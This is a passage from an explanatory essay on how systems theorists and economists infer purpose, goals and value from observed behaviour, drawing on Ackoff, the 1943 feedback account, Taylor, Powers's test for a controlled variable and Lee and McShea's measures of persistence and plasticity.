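# How Systems Theory Infers Value and Purpose from Behaviour

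## What it means to read value from behaviour

Systems theory studies wholes whose parts act on one another, such as machines, organisms, households and firms. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, several systems theorists tried to define purpose and value by what a system observably does, so that the same terms would fit a thermostat, a rat and a business. The economist Paul Samuelson had already tried something similar in 1938, when he proposed to define a consumer's preferences by her choices and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, to do without mental states altogether. Both projects rest on the everyday inference from what somebody does to what she wants.

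A woman who shops for food on foot might walk past the shop at the end of her street on most evenings to reach another one ten minutes farther on. A neighbour who watched her for a month would probably say that she prefers the far shop. Trips like hers are common. *U.S. food shoppers do not usually shop at the closest grocery store* (USDA Economic Research Service, 2015) reported that households above the poverty line lived on average 2.21 miles from the nearest supermarket that accepted food-assistance benefits, but travelled 3.98 miles to the store where they did most of their shopping. They may choose the farther store for its price, quality or selection, or because it is on their way home from work.

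### Three readings of the same walk

The woman may want a rye bread that only the far shop sells. She may wrongly believe that the near shop is shut in the evenings. Or she may have started going to the far shop before the near one existed and never stopped. All three explanations fit everything the neighbour saw.

The philosopher Francesco Guala's *Preferences* (2017) gives a close parallel, in which two diners both go to the pizzeria Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than its rival, Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but thinks it is closed that night. Their opposite preferences can lead to the same choice because, in standard economic theory, preferences and beliefs jointly produce behaviour. Daniel Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* adds physical constraints as a third factor. For example, a shopper with a bad knee might use the nearby shop every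 day but prefer one farther away.

Habit is harder to detect. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) looked for it using a strike that closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014. They used travel-card data to identify commuters who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. By the end of the following week, commuters who had travelled differently during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have switched to a different journey than those who had not. This is their preferred estimate; other ways of deciding whom the strike affected gave differences of between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The strike also changed behaviour more in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that some commuters had been wrong about their options.

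An observer who had watched the switchers only before the strike would have concluded that they preferred a route they dropped soon after trying another. The effect is modest, and to find it the economists had to assume that a commuter who keeps to a new route when the old one is open again prefers the new one. (They doubted that two days were enough to form a habit.) So their case against reading the earlier choices as preferences depends on reading the later choices as preferences, on the ground that the commuters knew more by then.

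The neighbour is in the same position. Watching the same walk on more evenings will not help him much if nothing else changes. He has to add assumptions about what the woman thinks her options are, what stands in her way, and what she would do if things were different. He can test some of these. If he tells her that the near shop stays open until ten and she starts going there, she probably thought it closed earlier. If the near shop begins to stock the same rye bread and she knows it, she should stop walking to the far shop if she went for the bread, but she may keep going if the walk is a habit. If it is a habit and the far shop closes for a week, she may never go back. Each test replaces a guess with evidence from her behaviour, but none settles the matter alone, because she might not trust the neighbour or she might like the exercise.

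### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary for stating the problem exactly comes from Russell Ackoff, an American specialist in operations research, which applies mathematics and scientific method to practical decisions. In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), Ackoff defined a *system* as a set of interrelated elements, each connected to every other directly or indirectly. A system's *environment* consists of the things outside it that can affect its state when they change. The shopper's environment includes the weather and the opening hours of both shops, but not the colour of a distant bus, because that colour doesn't affect her.

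The observer partly decides where a system ends. In Ackoff's example, an architect may treat a house with its heating, wiring and plumbing as one system, while a heating engineer may treat the heating as the system and the house as its environment. For a social psychologist, the house may be the environment of a family. The neighbour has a similar choice. If he takes the woman as the system, her husband's request for rye bread is part of her environment. If he takes the household, the request is an event inside the system, and the liking for rye may belong to the household but not to her.

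A *course of action* is one of the means open to the system, and an *outcome* is one of the possible results. Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, required both lists to be exclusive and exhaustive: the system takes exactly one course of action, and exactly one outcome occurs. Staying at home therefore has to be on the shopper's list, and visiting both shops has to be a separate entry. *Efficiency* connects the two lists. It is the probability that a given course of action produces a given outcome in a given environment, or in symbols

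E_ij = P(O_j | C_i, I, N),

where I is the individual, N the environment, C_i the course of action and O_j the outcome.

Suppose the far shop has rye bread on nine evenings in ten and the near shop on three in ten. Going to the far shop for rye bread then has an efficiency of 0.9, and going to the near shop has an efficiency of 0.3. If the woman goes to the far shop on four evenings in five and to the near shop on the fifth, she comes home with rye bread on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of her evenings. We can infer little about how much she values rye bread from this figure alone, because another woman with no interest in bread might get the same 78 per cent if her only shop stocks rye that often. How often an outcome occurs depends on both the system's choices and its environment. Ackoff's *relative value* is meant to remove the environment's effect. It is the probability that a system able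 to choose both its means and its ends would produce an outcome if it could have any outcome in the set with certainty.

A *preference* is somebody's ranking of one option above another. Liking the far shop is not yet a preference because it involves no comparison, and "the far shop is better" is not yet one because it doesn't say whose ranking it is. Scholars disagree about whether the ranking is a pattern in the shopper's choices or a state of her mind. An observer also has to decide how finely to describe the options. Hausman points out that he has no general preference between coffee and beer, since it depends on whether he is having breakfast or has just mown the lawn on a hot afternoon. The shopper may likewise prefer the far shop only on dry evenings. But a neighbour who treats every evening as a new option describes the options too finely, because no two of her choices could then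 conflict and he could learn nothing about Tuesday from what she did on Monday.

*Utility* is a number that represents preference. The word still misleads people because economists once used it to mean an amount of pleasure. When the outcomes are certain, the number only marks a place in a ranking, so 2 for the far shop and 1 for the near one represent the same preference as 100 and 7. When the outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter too. Decision theorists choose the numbers so that a person prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Say the shopper's utilities are 10 for rye bread after a short walk, 8 for rye bread after a long one, 3 for a short walk and no rye, and 0 for a long walk and no rye. The far shop's expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 and the near shop's is 0.3 ×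 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, so she should prefer the far one. If the near shop began to have rye on seven evenings in ten, its expected utility would rise to 7.9 and she should change shops, even though her tastes would be the same.

### Evidence, definition and reduction

The claim that behaviour shows what somebody values can mean quite different things. The mildest version is that behaviour is *evidence* of value. If a neighbour thinks that a woman likes rye bread, he should be able to name something she does, or would do, that she would not do if she didn't like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* classes this demand as an attitude rather than a doctrine, and hardly anyone objects to it. It leaves open what value itself is. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) draws a comparison with archaeology, where the evidence is old pots and pans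 but the theories are about how people lived.

A stronger view is that behaviour *defines* value. On this view, "the woman values rye above white bread" means that she picks rye, or would pick it, under conditions the definition specifies. A theorist may offer this as a technical definition for a specific purpose, or as an account of what people already mean by "value". Philosophers who make the second kind of claim about mental words in general are called analytical behaviourists.

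Defining preference by behaviour rules out a mistake that is possible when behaviour is only evidence of preference. Suppose a woman walks past a near shop to a farther one, and her neighbour concludes that she prefers the far shop. If her walks are only evidence, he can discover that he misread them because she thought the near shop was shut. If he defines the shop she prefers as the one she goes to, she prefers the far shop whatever she believed about the near one. He can avoid this result by adding that she must know both shops are open, but his definition then includes a belief, which he must also define in terms of behaviour.

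The strongest claim is a *reduction* of value to behaviour. Once somebody has described everything the woman does and would do, no further fact remains about what she values. In *Behaviourism, analytic*, David Braddon-Mitchell (1998) gives what he regards as the most telling objection to this view. Brad behaves jealously at the slightest provocation, and most people would say that he does so because he feels jealous. But if feeling jealous just is the tendency to behave like that, it cannot cause the behaviour, since nothing causes itself. Likewise, a wish for rye bread could not cause the woman to go past the near shop, because saying she has the wish would just be a short way of saying that she goes past it and would do so again.

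Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A doctor can define fever as a temperature above 38 degrees and still think there is much more to find out about what is happening in the patient. Conversely, water is nothing more than H2O, although nobody could have learnt that from the meaning of the word "water". Somebody could likewise hold that valuing is nothing more than a disposition to behave, and admit that this is not what the word means.

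Even so, people easily move from one of these claims to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the step from "behaviour warrants the attribution" to "the state consists in behaviour" short and in some ways appealing, because people learn words like "desire" from what others do in certain circumstances. In economics, the term *revealed preference* has made the step easier because it covers both the practice of recovering preferences from choices and the proposal to define them as choices. Guala describes these as the ideas that behaviour manifests preferences and that preferences are behaviour. Dietrich and List find the two conflated in the work of the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that only choices should test an economic theory and also that the theory has no content beyond its implications for choice. The second claim does not follow from the first,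 as the archaeologists' pots show, and would need a separate argument.

### A kept state, a sought end and a ranking

What the neighbour is trying to infer also matters. He might conclude only that the woman *keeps a state*, in this case always having bread in her kitchen. A heating system also keeps a state, because it holds the room near a set temperature by switching on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Ackoff put the compass in the same class, since it keeps pointing to magnetic north as its surroundings change. An observer needs to see disturbances to establish that a system keeps a state. If guests eat all the bread on a Tuesday and the woman goes shopping a day early, the neighbour learns more than he would from watching her shop every Wednesday for a month.

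He might conclude instead that she *seeks an end*. The evidence for this would be that she varies her means until she gets a particular result. Ackoff's example is an electronic rat in a maze, which turns right when it hits a wall, tries left if that fails, and goes back the way it came if that fails too. The shopper would give similar evidence if she found the far shop out of rye bread, tried a third shop, then a bakery, and went home as soon as she had a loaf. Both the heating system and the rat are *goal-directed*, meaning that they tend to reach or keep a particular state despite disturbances or different starting points. Neither shows any sign of weighing one goal against another.

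To infer how a system ranks its ends, an observer has to see, or have good grounds to predict, what it does when more than one end is within its reach. A woman who always brings home rye bread from a shop that sells nothing else has not shown that she ranks it above white. Ackoff took human beings as the most familiar systems that can choose different ends in the same conditions. Even a firm ranking does not show how strong the preference is. An observer may know that she ranks rye above white without knowing whether she would walk an extra minute or an extra hour for it.

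The walk he has been watching is weak evidence for any of these, because she takes the same route to the same shop in much the same conditions, and a steady habit would look no different. He would learn more from evenings when something goes wrong.

### The main positions

Theorists disagree about how much an account of purpose or value can draw from behaviour alone. The feedback theorists of the 1940s held that a system has a purpose when it uses the difference between its current state and its goal to guide its behaviour. Ackoff reserved "purposeful" for systems that choose their ends as well as their means, and he measured the value of an end by the probability that the system would choose it. Decision theorists derive numerical values from a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Mentalists hold that such preferences are real states of mind that cause behaviour,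 while behaviourists treat them only as a way of describing patterns of choice. Many philosophers of action say that a person's purpose is the reason for which she acts. Interpretationists hold instead that a system has whatever purposes are attributed to it by the interpretation that makes the most sense of its behaviour as a whole.

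## Purpose as the correction of error: feedback accounts and their tests

The feedback account of purpose began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a seven-page essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. They proposed studying any object, living or not, by how its output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. They deliberately ignored what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, and argued that the same analysis would then work for machines and animals.

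### The 1943 classification

Behaviour, in their sense, is any change in an object relative to its surroundings. That covers nearly everything, so they narrowed it in steps. They set aside *passive* behaviour, in which the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone or a bird soars on the wind. The rest is *active*, and active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. (This is a much wider use of "purposeful" than Ackoff's.)

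A roulette wheel fails this test because its makers design it to have no goal. A clock also fails, because although its maker had a purpose and its hands move in an orderly way, they don't move towards a final position. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A homing torpedo passes because, if its target ship turns, the signals reaching the torpedo change and its rudder steers it towards the ship's new position. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching a goal is part of how they work, not just something their users intend.

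They then asked whether signals from the goal guide the behaviour while it is going on. In *negative feedback*, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does, in a way that tends to close the gap. The torpedo works like this. A snake striking at a frog probably doesn't, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The essay also holds that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. The snake gets these when it sees the frog before striking, and only the strike itself runs without feedback.

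"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" kept the old philosophical word *teleological*, meaning "directed to an end", for behaviour that negative feedback controls. Teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback doesn't require this, since the torpedo's rudder moves in response to a signal that has already arrived.

Feedback can also fail when the corrections are too large. Suppose a machine turns to face a light, and each correction is one and a half times the error. An error of 10 degrees becomes 5 degrees on the other side, then 2.5 degrees on the first side, and the machine settles. If each correction is two and a half times the error, 10 degrees becomes 15 on the other side, then 22.5 on the first, and the machine swings ever more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum,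 a brain region involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more as it nears his mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Their only evidence was this resemblance, but nobody would reach the hypothesis by asking what the patient wants, since he wants to drink as much as anyone does.

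Their last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that people might differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can manage.

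The weak point here is the phrase "may be interpreted". They admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. A man who decides to drink selects the goal of bringing the glass to his mouth, not a sequence of muscle contractions. They called the purpose of such an act a physiological fact, and they may have been right. But the goal a man selects is neither an input nor an output, so their defence relies on something their own method leaves out.

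### Taylor's objections and the reply

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor examined these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observed that a perfectly still object would count as behaving if the things around it moved. He also noted that the original essay never defines "correlation", and took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, far too many things have goals. Even a roulette ball ends up in a definite spatial relationship to the pocket it lands in.

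Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly assuming a human purpose. We know what a navy wants from a torpedo, but an observer who didn't know might watch several torpedoes miss and conclude that their goal was to run out of fuel and sink, since they all ended that way.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier essay. They used the example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, of a car that follows a man, and asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical controls steered it instead of a human driver. They also complained that Taylor had attacked their idea of purpose without offering his own.

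The car example is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines cannot have purposes because they are machines, but it does much less to show how an observer finds out which purpose a machine has. A car that stays ten metres behind a man could be hunting him, guarding him or waiting for him to turn off the road. We would probably learn more about its purpose by seeing what it did if he fell over.

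Taylor accepted the complaint and gave his own account in a rejoinder. He proposed that a person behaves purposefully when she wants something and acts in a way she believes will bring it about. She need not be conscious of either the desire or the belief. Taylor wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. He remarked in passing that a person need not watch her own behaviour to learn what her purpose is. He also pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had published virtually the same theory as the cyberneticists in 1917, with the thermostat among his examples.

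Taylor's broad sense of "belief" makes his position harder to defend. If a man can believe something about a chair without ever having thought about it, Taylor needs some further reason to deny that the torpedo believes the ship is ahead of it. The exchange still clarified the disagreement. Taylor thinks a purpose helps to produce behaviour, whereas the 1943 definition treats having a purpose as behaving in a certain way.

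### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959, another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, pointed out that people have pursued goals that do not exist, such as the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail (recounted in Lee and McShea, 2020, *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*). Feedback from the goal cannot have guided them, because no signal can come from a thing that isn't there. Milder cases are common in ordinary life. If the woman who likes rye bread walks to the far shop on a day when the baker is ill, she is seeking a loaf that nobody has baked.

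A feedback theorist can reply that the signals come from other things, such as the shop's sign, and that the woman compares what she finds with a standard she carries with her. This is sensible, but it changes the theory. The 1943 definition made the goal a relation to an outside object, which anybody could in principle observe. Now part of the goal is inside the system, and the observer has to infer it.

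The other problem Scheffler raises is that several goals may fit the same behaviour equally well. A torpedo that closes on a ship also closes on the ship's engines and its captain. These distances all shrink together, so an observer who knows only that the torpedo corrects its error cannot tell which error it is correcting. Watching more attacks of the same kind will not help. The observer could test whether the torpedo tracks sound by having the ship stop its engines and tow a loud buoy, because a torpedo that tracks sound would go for the buoy.

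### Persistence and plasticity

Several writers of the time looked for marks of goal-directedness that do not depend on signals from a goal. Lee and McShea trace two such marks to Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. A torpedo drawn off course by the noise of passing whales, for example, turns back towards the ship once they have gone. *Plasticity* is the ability to find a path to the goal from different starting points, as when the torpedo reaches the ship whether a submarine fires it from the south or the west. In 1950 Sommerhoff required a goal-directed system to modify its behaviour in relation to its target, and in 1953 Braithwaite made plasticity the distinguishing mark of goal-directedness.

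These criteria help a little with the Grail, since a knight may keep returning to his search after every interruption, although he can never show plasticity by reaching the Grail. But the criteria are too broad. A ball in a bowl meets them because it rolls back to the bottom after every nudge and gets there from any point on the side, yet few people would call it goal-directed.

Nagel excluded the ball by considering how the system works. In a goal-directed system, he argued, several parts respond to one another, so that when a disturbance changes some of them, others change to compensate. Unlike the ball, the torpedo has such parts. The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that Nagel's account requires a system to be capable of reaching its goal, which leaves impossible goals unexplained. Nagel's solution is also a problem for anybody who wants to define purpose by behaviour, because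 it requires the observer to examine the system's internal workings.

Lee and McShea class the 1943 account as a theory of internal mechanism, while *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) classes it as behaviourist. Both classifications are defensible, because Rosenblueth and colleagues refused to look inside the object, but their phrase "controlled by its error" sounds like a description of its internal workings. An observer can partly test for such control from outside, by interfering with the object and seeing whether it compensates.

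### Two measurements

Lee and McShea gave up the search for a definition and measured persistence and plasticity in systems that most people already accept as goal-directed. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G is the number of moves towards the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would go towards the goal. A system that moves at random scores 0 on average, and one that always moves towards the goal scores 1. For plasticity they plotted the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fitted a straight line and took Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the line. If every extra centimetre of distance adds one centimetre to the path, Q is 1. If it adds two, Q is 0.5.

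One of their systems was the bacterium *E. coli*, which other researchers had filmed in a narrow channel with an attractive chemical more concentrated at one end. These bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random direction, and they swim for longer before tumbling when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded positions every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went towards the higher concentration, against 50 per cent by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.045. In most of the channel, persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05.

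Their other system was a person who moved one finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. In 40 runs, he first felt the warmth at an average of 3.9 grid units from the source, or about ten centimetres. Between one and two units from the source, 89 of his 136 moves went towards it, and his persistence was 0.44. His persistence was only 0.09 between eight and nine units away, but it rose again to about 0.25 between ten and twelve units, where he could usually feel no warmth. Lee and McShea attribute such scores to his keeping away from the edges of the plate and trying places he had not yet explored. A sensible way of searching can therefore look like movement towards a goal even when the searcher doesn't know where the goal is.

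The bacteria scored higher on plasticity, at 0.71 for one goal line and 0.50 for another, against 0.18 for the person. But Lee and McShea chose the first goal line arbitrarily, and they counted only bacteria that reached a line in the time available. A bacterium that wanders is more likely to run out of time than one that swims straight, so the ones that arrived probably make the whole group look more direct than it was, though Lee and McShea saw no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope. Bacteria that swam at random and happened to arrive quickly would also look direct.

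Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity while the person scored the reverse. The case for degrees is good, because the person's persistence varied so much within one task. The comparison is weaker evidence for independence, since they say the two set-ups were too different to compare the species meaningfully. They support independence better by imagining two people, one who makes tiny zigzags that nearly all bring him slightly closer to his goal, and another who dawdles most of the time but occasionally makes a long dash straight towards hers.

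Neither measure can be used to discover a goal, because the observer has to know where the goal is before counting the moves towards it. The measures also have no threshold score at which a system becomes goal-directed, and they do not yet cover systems that flee from something or pursue several goals at once.

### Mistakes and markers

Hill and colleagues start from the ways an action can go wrong. An animal may act too early or too late, do too much or too little, or direct its action at the wrong thing. They argue that any account of goal-directed action must distinguish these mistakes from successes, and they add this requirement to a formulation of Nagel's.

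Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. An injured blood vessel normally exposes collagen, a protein that contains a short, repeated sequence of amino acids. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, have a receptor for this sequence, not for the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a *marker*, meaning a physical thing that indicates the presence of something that may require action. Markers can also stop an action. A full stomach helps to stop a meal long before the food nourishes the tissues, which takes hours. An animal that kept eating until then would overeat badly.

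A marker can occur without the thing it normally indicates. If a fatty plaque in an artery exposes the same sequence, a clot may form and block the artery even though there is no injury to seal. Toads approach a dummy rectangle that moves in the direction of its long side, as a worm does. Markers thus offer a natural answer to Scheffler's problem of the missing goal, at least for animals. The toad can hunt a worm that doesn't exist because the signals that guide it come from the marker.

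An observer who had seen the toad's behaviour only in the laboratory might conclude that its goal was to approach moving rectangles, not worms, and that it made no mistake. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a similar difficulty for Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells by the same means it uses against infections, so Nagel's account seems to imply that destroying those cells is its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the markers on the two kinds of cell are indistinguishable.

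This reply is plausible, but it relies on knowing what an immune system does for an animal's survival, which nobody could learn from watching the diseased immune system alone. Hill and colleagues report no measurements of their own, but they give biologists other things to test besides movement towards a target, such as whether an action starts when the animal needs it and what triggers it.

### Powers's test for a controlled variable

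William Powers, an American control theorist, had a method for finding a goal that the observer does not know in advance. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that psychologists had misread feedback from the start because they thought it controlled a system's output. A control system keeps its input steady, meaning the quantity that it senses. In a house with a thermostat, the temperature stays near 20 degrees while the boiler runs a lot on cold days and hardly at all on warm ones, so someone who studied only the boiler would mostly learn about the weather.

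A system's *reference value* is the value at which it keeps its input. Powers blamed part of the confusion on a diagram of Wiener's in which an arrow shows the reference entering the system from outside. This is right for a thermostat, because somebody sets the dial, but psychologists mistook the arrow for a stimulus. Powers held that processes inside a living organism set its reference, and that "purpose" is just another name for this reference. Outsiders can observe it only indirectly, as the state to which the organism keeps returning some quantity. Such a reference can exist even if the object sought, such as the Grail, does not.

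His test for a controlled variable follows from this. The observer guesses which quantity the system controls and calculates how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing to oppose it. Then he applies the disturbance. If the quantity changes about as much as he calculated, his guess was wrong. If it hardly changes because the system's action cancels the disturbance, the guess may be right. He must also check that the system senses the quantity, for instance by blocking its view. This last step should exclude the ball in the bowl, because the ball doesn't sense anything.

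Powers tried the test on people who sat at a screen with a control stick. In one experiment, the screen showed four short bars, each of which moved up and down under its own random disturbance from a computer. The stick moved all four bars by the same amount, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the subject to pick any bar and hold it as steady as possible. The position of a bar that moves with the stick is

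bar = stick + disturbance,

so if the disturbance pushes this bar up by 6 units, the subject has to push it down by 6. An observer who assumes that stick and disturbance are unrelated will add their variances, which measure how widely each of them fluctuates. With a variance of 100 for each, he should expect a variance of 200 for the bar. If the subject is controlling that bar, it will be far smaller.

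Powers expressed the comparison as a stability factor, which is zero when a bar varies as much as expected and negative when it varies less. The factor was typically between −4 and −9 for the bar the subject was controlling. For the other bars, it was between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to 0 on runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the controlled bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the other bars made no difference.

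Without the test, an observer who looked for the bar that moved most closely with the subject's hand would tend to pick a wrong one. In Powers's experiments, the position of the stick normally had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the quantity that the subject was controlling, but its correlation with quantities that the subject was ignoring could be as high as 0.8 on short runs. The correlation between the stick and the disturbance to the controlled quantity was normally above 0.99 in size, although the subject could detect that disturbance only through the tiny movements left in the controlled quantity.

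This gives Scheffler's problem of multiple goals a practical answer, at least where the observer can disturb the candidate goals separately. It worked well in the laboratory partly because Powers had built the candidates into the apparatus. He used practised subjects, though he did not report how many, and had told them to hold something steady. In a further experiment he asked them to control some other aspect of the display, such as the distance between two bars. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. He counted at least 16 aspects that a person could control in this simple display. The neighbour who watches a woman go shopping has many more possible goals to consider, and may not think of the right one.

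### What a controlled variable leaves open

A successful test shows what level of something a system maintains, which is easy to confuse with how much the system values it. Powers applied his equations to an animal that gets a food pellet after a set number of lever presses. Suppose a rat keeps its supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the rat presses 20 times a minute, and if the experimenter raises the requirement to 20 presses, it should press 40 times a minute. If the experimenter returns to 10 presses and adds a free pellet every two minutes, the rat should slow to 15 presses a minute. Powers notes that animals do press faster as the requirement rises, though he allows that the calculation would not hold under extreme schedules. An observer who measured value by effort would think the rat valued food twice as much when each pellet took 20 presses, even though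 only the number of presses required had changed.

The test also doesn't show how the rat ranks food against anything else. The rat might keep its water intake and temperature steady too, and an experimenter could find the reference value for each without learning which the rat would give up if it could not have all three. The four-bar experiment comes closer to a choice, since the subject could hold only one bar at a time. But she may have picked the second bar because it was nearest the middle of the screen, and she might pick another next time. To learn whether she ranks it above the others, Powers would have had to offer her the choice repeatedly, with all the bars equally easy to hold. A thermostat can't be tested this way because it has only one end, which is why Ackoff put it in a lower class than the systems whose values he wanted to measure.

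## Value as the probability of choice: Ackoff's purposeful systems

Relative value, Ackoff's measure of how much a system values an outcome, applies only to systems that choose their ends. Ackoff therefore had to specify which systems do this, and then separate what they choose from what their surroundings let them get.

### From Singer to *On Purposeful Systems*

Ackoff's approach goes back to the philosopher Edgar Singer, who coined the phrase "mind is behavior" in 1910. *Mind as an Experimental Object* (Dennen, 2022) sets out his argument. Singer held that it is meaningless to say something exists unless somebody can check it. Only experience can do that, and all anyone can experience of another creature's mind is the creature's behaviour. He concluded that the word "mind" means behaviour. This last step is doubtful, because it turns the evidence for minds into a definition of them.

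For Singer, behaviour included both what a creature has already done and *virtual behaviour*, which is what we would have reason to expect if we tried certain experiments. Ackoff's relative value is virtual behaviour because it is the probability of a choice in conditions that may never occur.

Singer also held that the purpose of an act is always among its results. To find it, an observer looks for the average common result when many similar organisms do similar things. When hens lay eggs, for example, that result is chickens, though not every egg produces one. If a creature does something only once, nobody can discover the purpose of that act. However, the average depends on the sample, and on a commercial farm the most common result of laying an egg is that someone eats it.

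His method for a single person was better. Singer imagined meeting a friend who was on his way to dine at his club, and inviting him to dine somewhere else. If the friend accepts, his purpose was not to dine at the club but to dine well. Singer then offers worse and worse dinners, and if the friend keeps accepting, he only wanted to fill his stomach. If he agrees to do something that has nothing in common with dinner, he has a weak will. Like Powers with his four bars, Singer looks for what stays the same while he changes other things. (He does not change everything. The friend may want Singer's company, which comes with every one of these invitations.)

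Singer thought that such knowledge was always statistical, and that we can answer a question about A's mind only by studying B, C and D as well, but Ackoff's probabilities belong to one individual or one group. The difference matters when an observer infers values from frequencies. Suppose that on a typical day seven goats in a herd of ten go to the food and three go to the water. Each goat might choose food 70 per cent of the time, or seven goats might always choose food and the other three always water. The herd's figures would be the same in both cases, but the values of the individual goats would be very different.

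Singer's philosophy reached Ackoff largely through C. West Churchman, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on ammunition inspection during the Second World War. According to the operations research society INFORMS, Ackoff was Churchman's first doctoral student. *Russell Ackoff* (Ramage and Shipp, 2020) recounts that the two wrote Ackoff's dissertation together and, when the university asked which parts were Ackoff's, picked chapters at random. Ackoff got his doctorate but lost his teaching fellowship. In 1951 both men moved to the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, where they founded the first academic programme in operations research and did studies for industry. The industrial studies gave them a practical reason to measure value, since a firm that wants both lower costs and faster deliveries has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

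Ackoff later became close to Fred Emery, an Australian psychologist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and in 1972 they published *On Purposeful Systems*. The book treats individual and social behaviour as a system of purposeful events, and builds up from mechanical concepts to function, choice and goal-seeking. Social Science That Actually Works' *Behind the Scenes*, an archive of notes and letters by Emery and his associates, calls the book an "uneasy aggregate" of the two men's ideas and says they spent two years in the 1980s trying to work together again, with a sequel in mind, but failed. The archive reflects Emery's side and may exaggerate the split, but it is a good reason not to assume that Emery would have accepted the definitions in Ackoff's own papers of 1962 and 1971.

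### Six kinds of system

The 1971 classification depends on how changes in a system come about. In a *reaction*, an earlier event is sufficient to cause the change, as when somebody turns a switch and a light comes on. In a *response*, the earlier event is necessary but not sufficient. A woman who turns on the light when it gets dark is responding, because she could have sat in the dark. An *act* requires no change in the environment. Ackoff then sorts systems by whether their behaviour and its outcome are fixed, determined by events, or chosen.

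| Kind of system | Behaviour | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, and events determine it | Fixed | A heating system with a thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses it | Fixed | An electronic rat in a maze |
| Multi-goal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, and the starting state determines it | A computer that plays noughts and crosses or draughts, as instructed |
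| Purposive | Varies, and the system chooses it | As above, but all the goals have something in common | The same computer, because it tries to win both games |
| Purposeful | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, and the system chooses it | A human being |
| Ideal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses it | The system chooses goals that bring it ever closer to an ideal | A scientist who keeps reducing errors of observation |

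A state-maintaining system can adapt to changes around it but cannot learn. Ackoff defines learning as getting better at reaching a goal while conditions stay the same, and a system can do this only if it can choose its behaviour. The electronic rat can learn if it has a memory, since it can go straight to the path that worked last time. The computer can choose its moves but cannot choose which game it plays. A purposeful system chooses its ends as well as its means, so it can change its goal even when nothing around it or inside it has changed.

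"Choice" means less here than in ordinary speech. The rat follows a fixed rule, but Ackoff credits it with choice because it can respond to the same wall in several ways. He also builds a choosing system out of two parts that only react. One part closes any open windows when the room gets cold. If the room is still cold a little later, the other part turns on the furnace. Ackoff classes the pair as goal-seeking because it has two ways of dealing with a cold room. But an observer who counts whether the windows are open as part of the room's state will see one fixed reaction to a cold room with open windows and another to a cold room with closed ones. To that observer, the pair is only state-maintaining. Ackoff accepted that the researcher decides which properties make up a system's state, so the researcher also partly decides whether the system has a choice.

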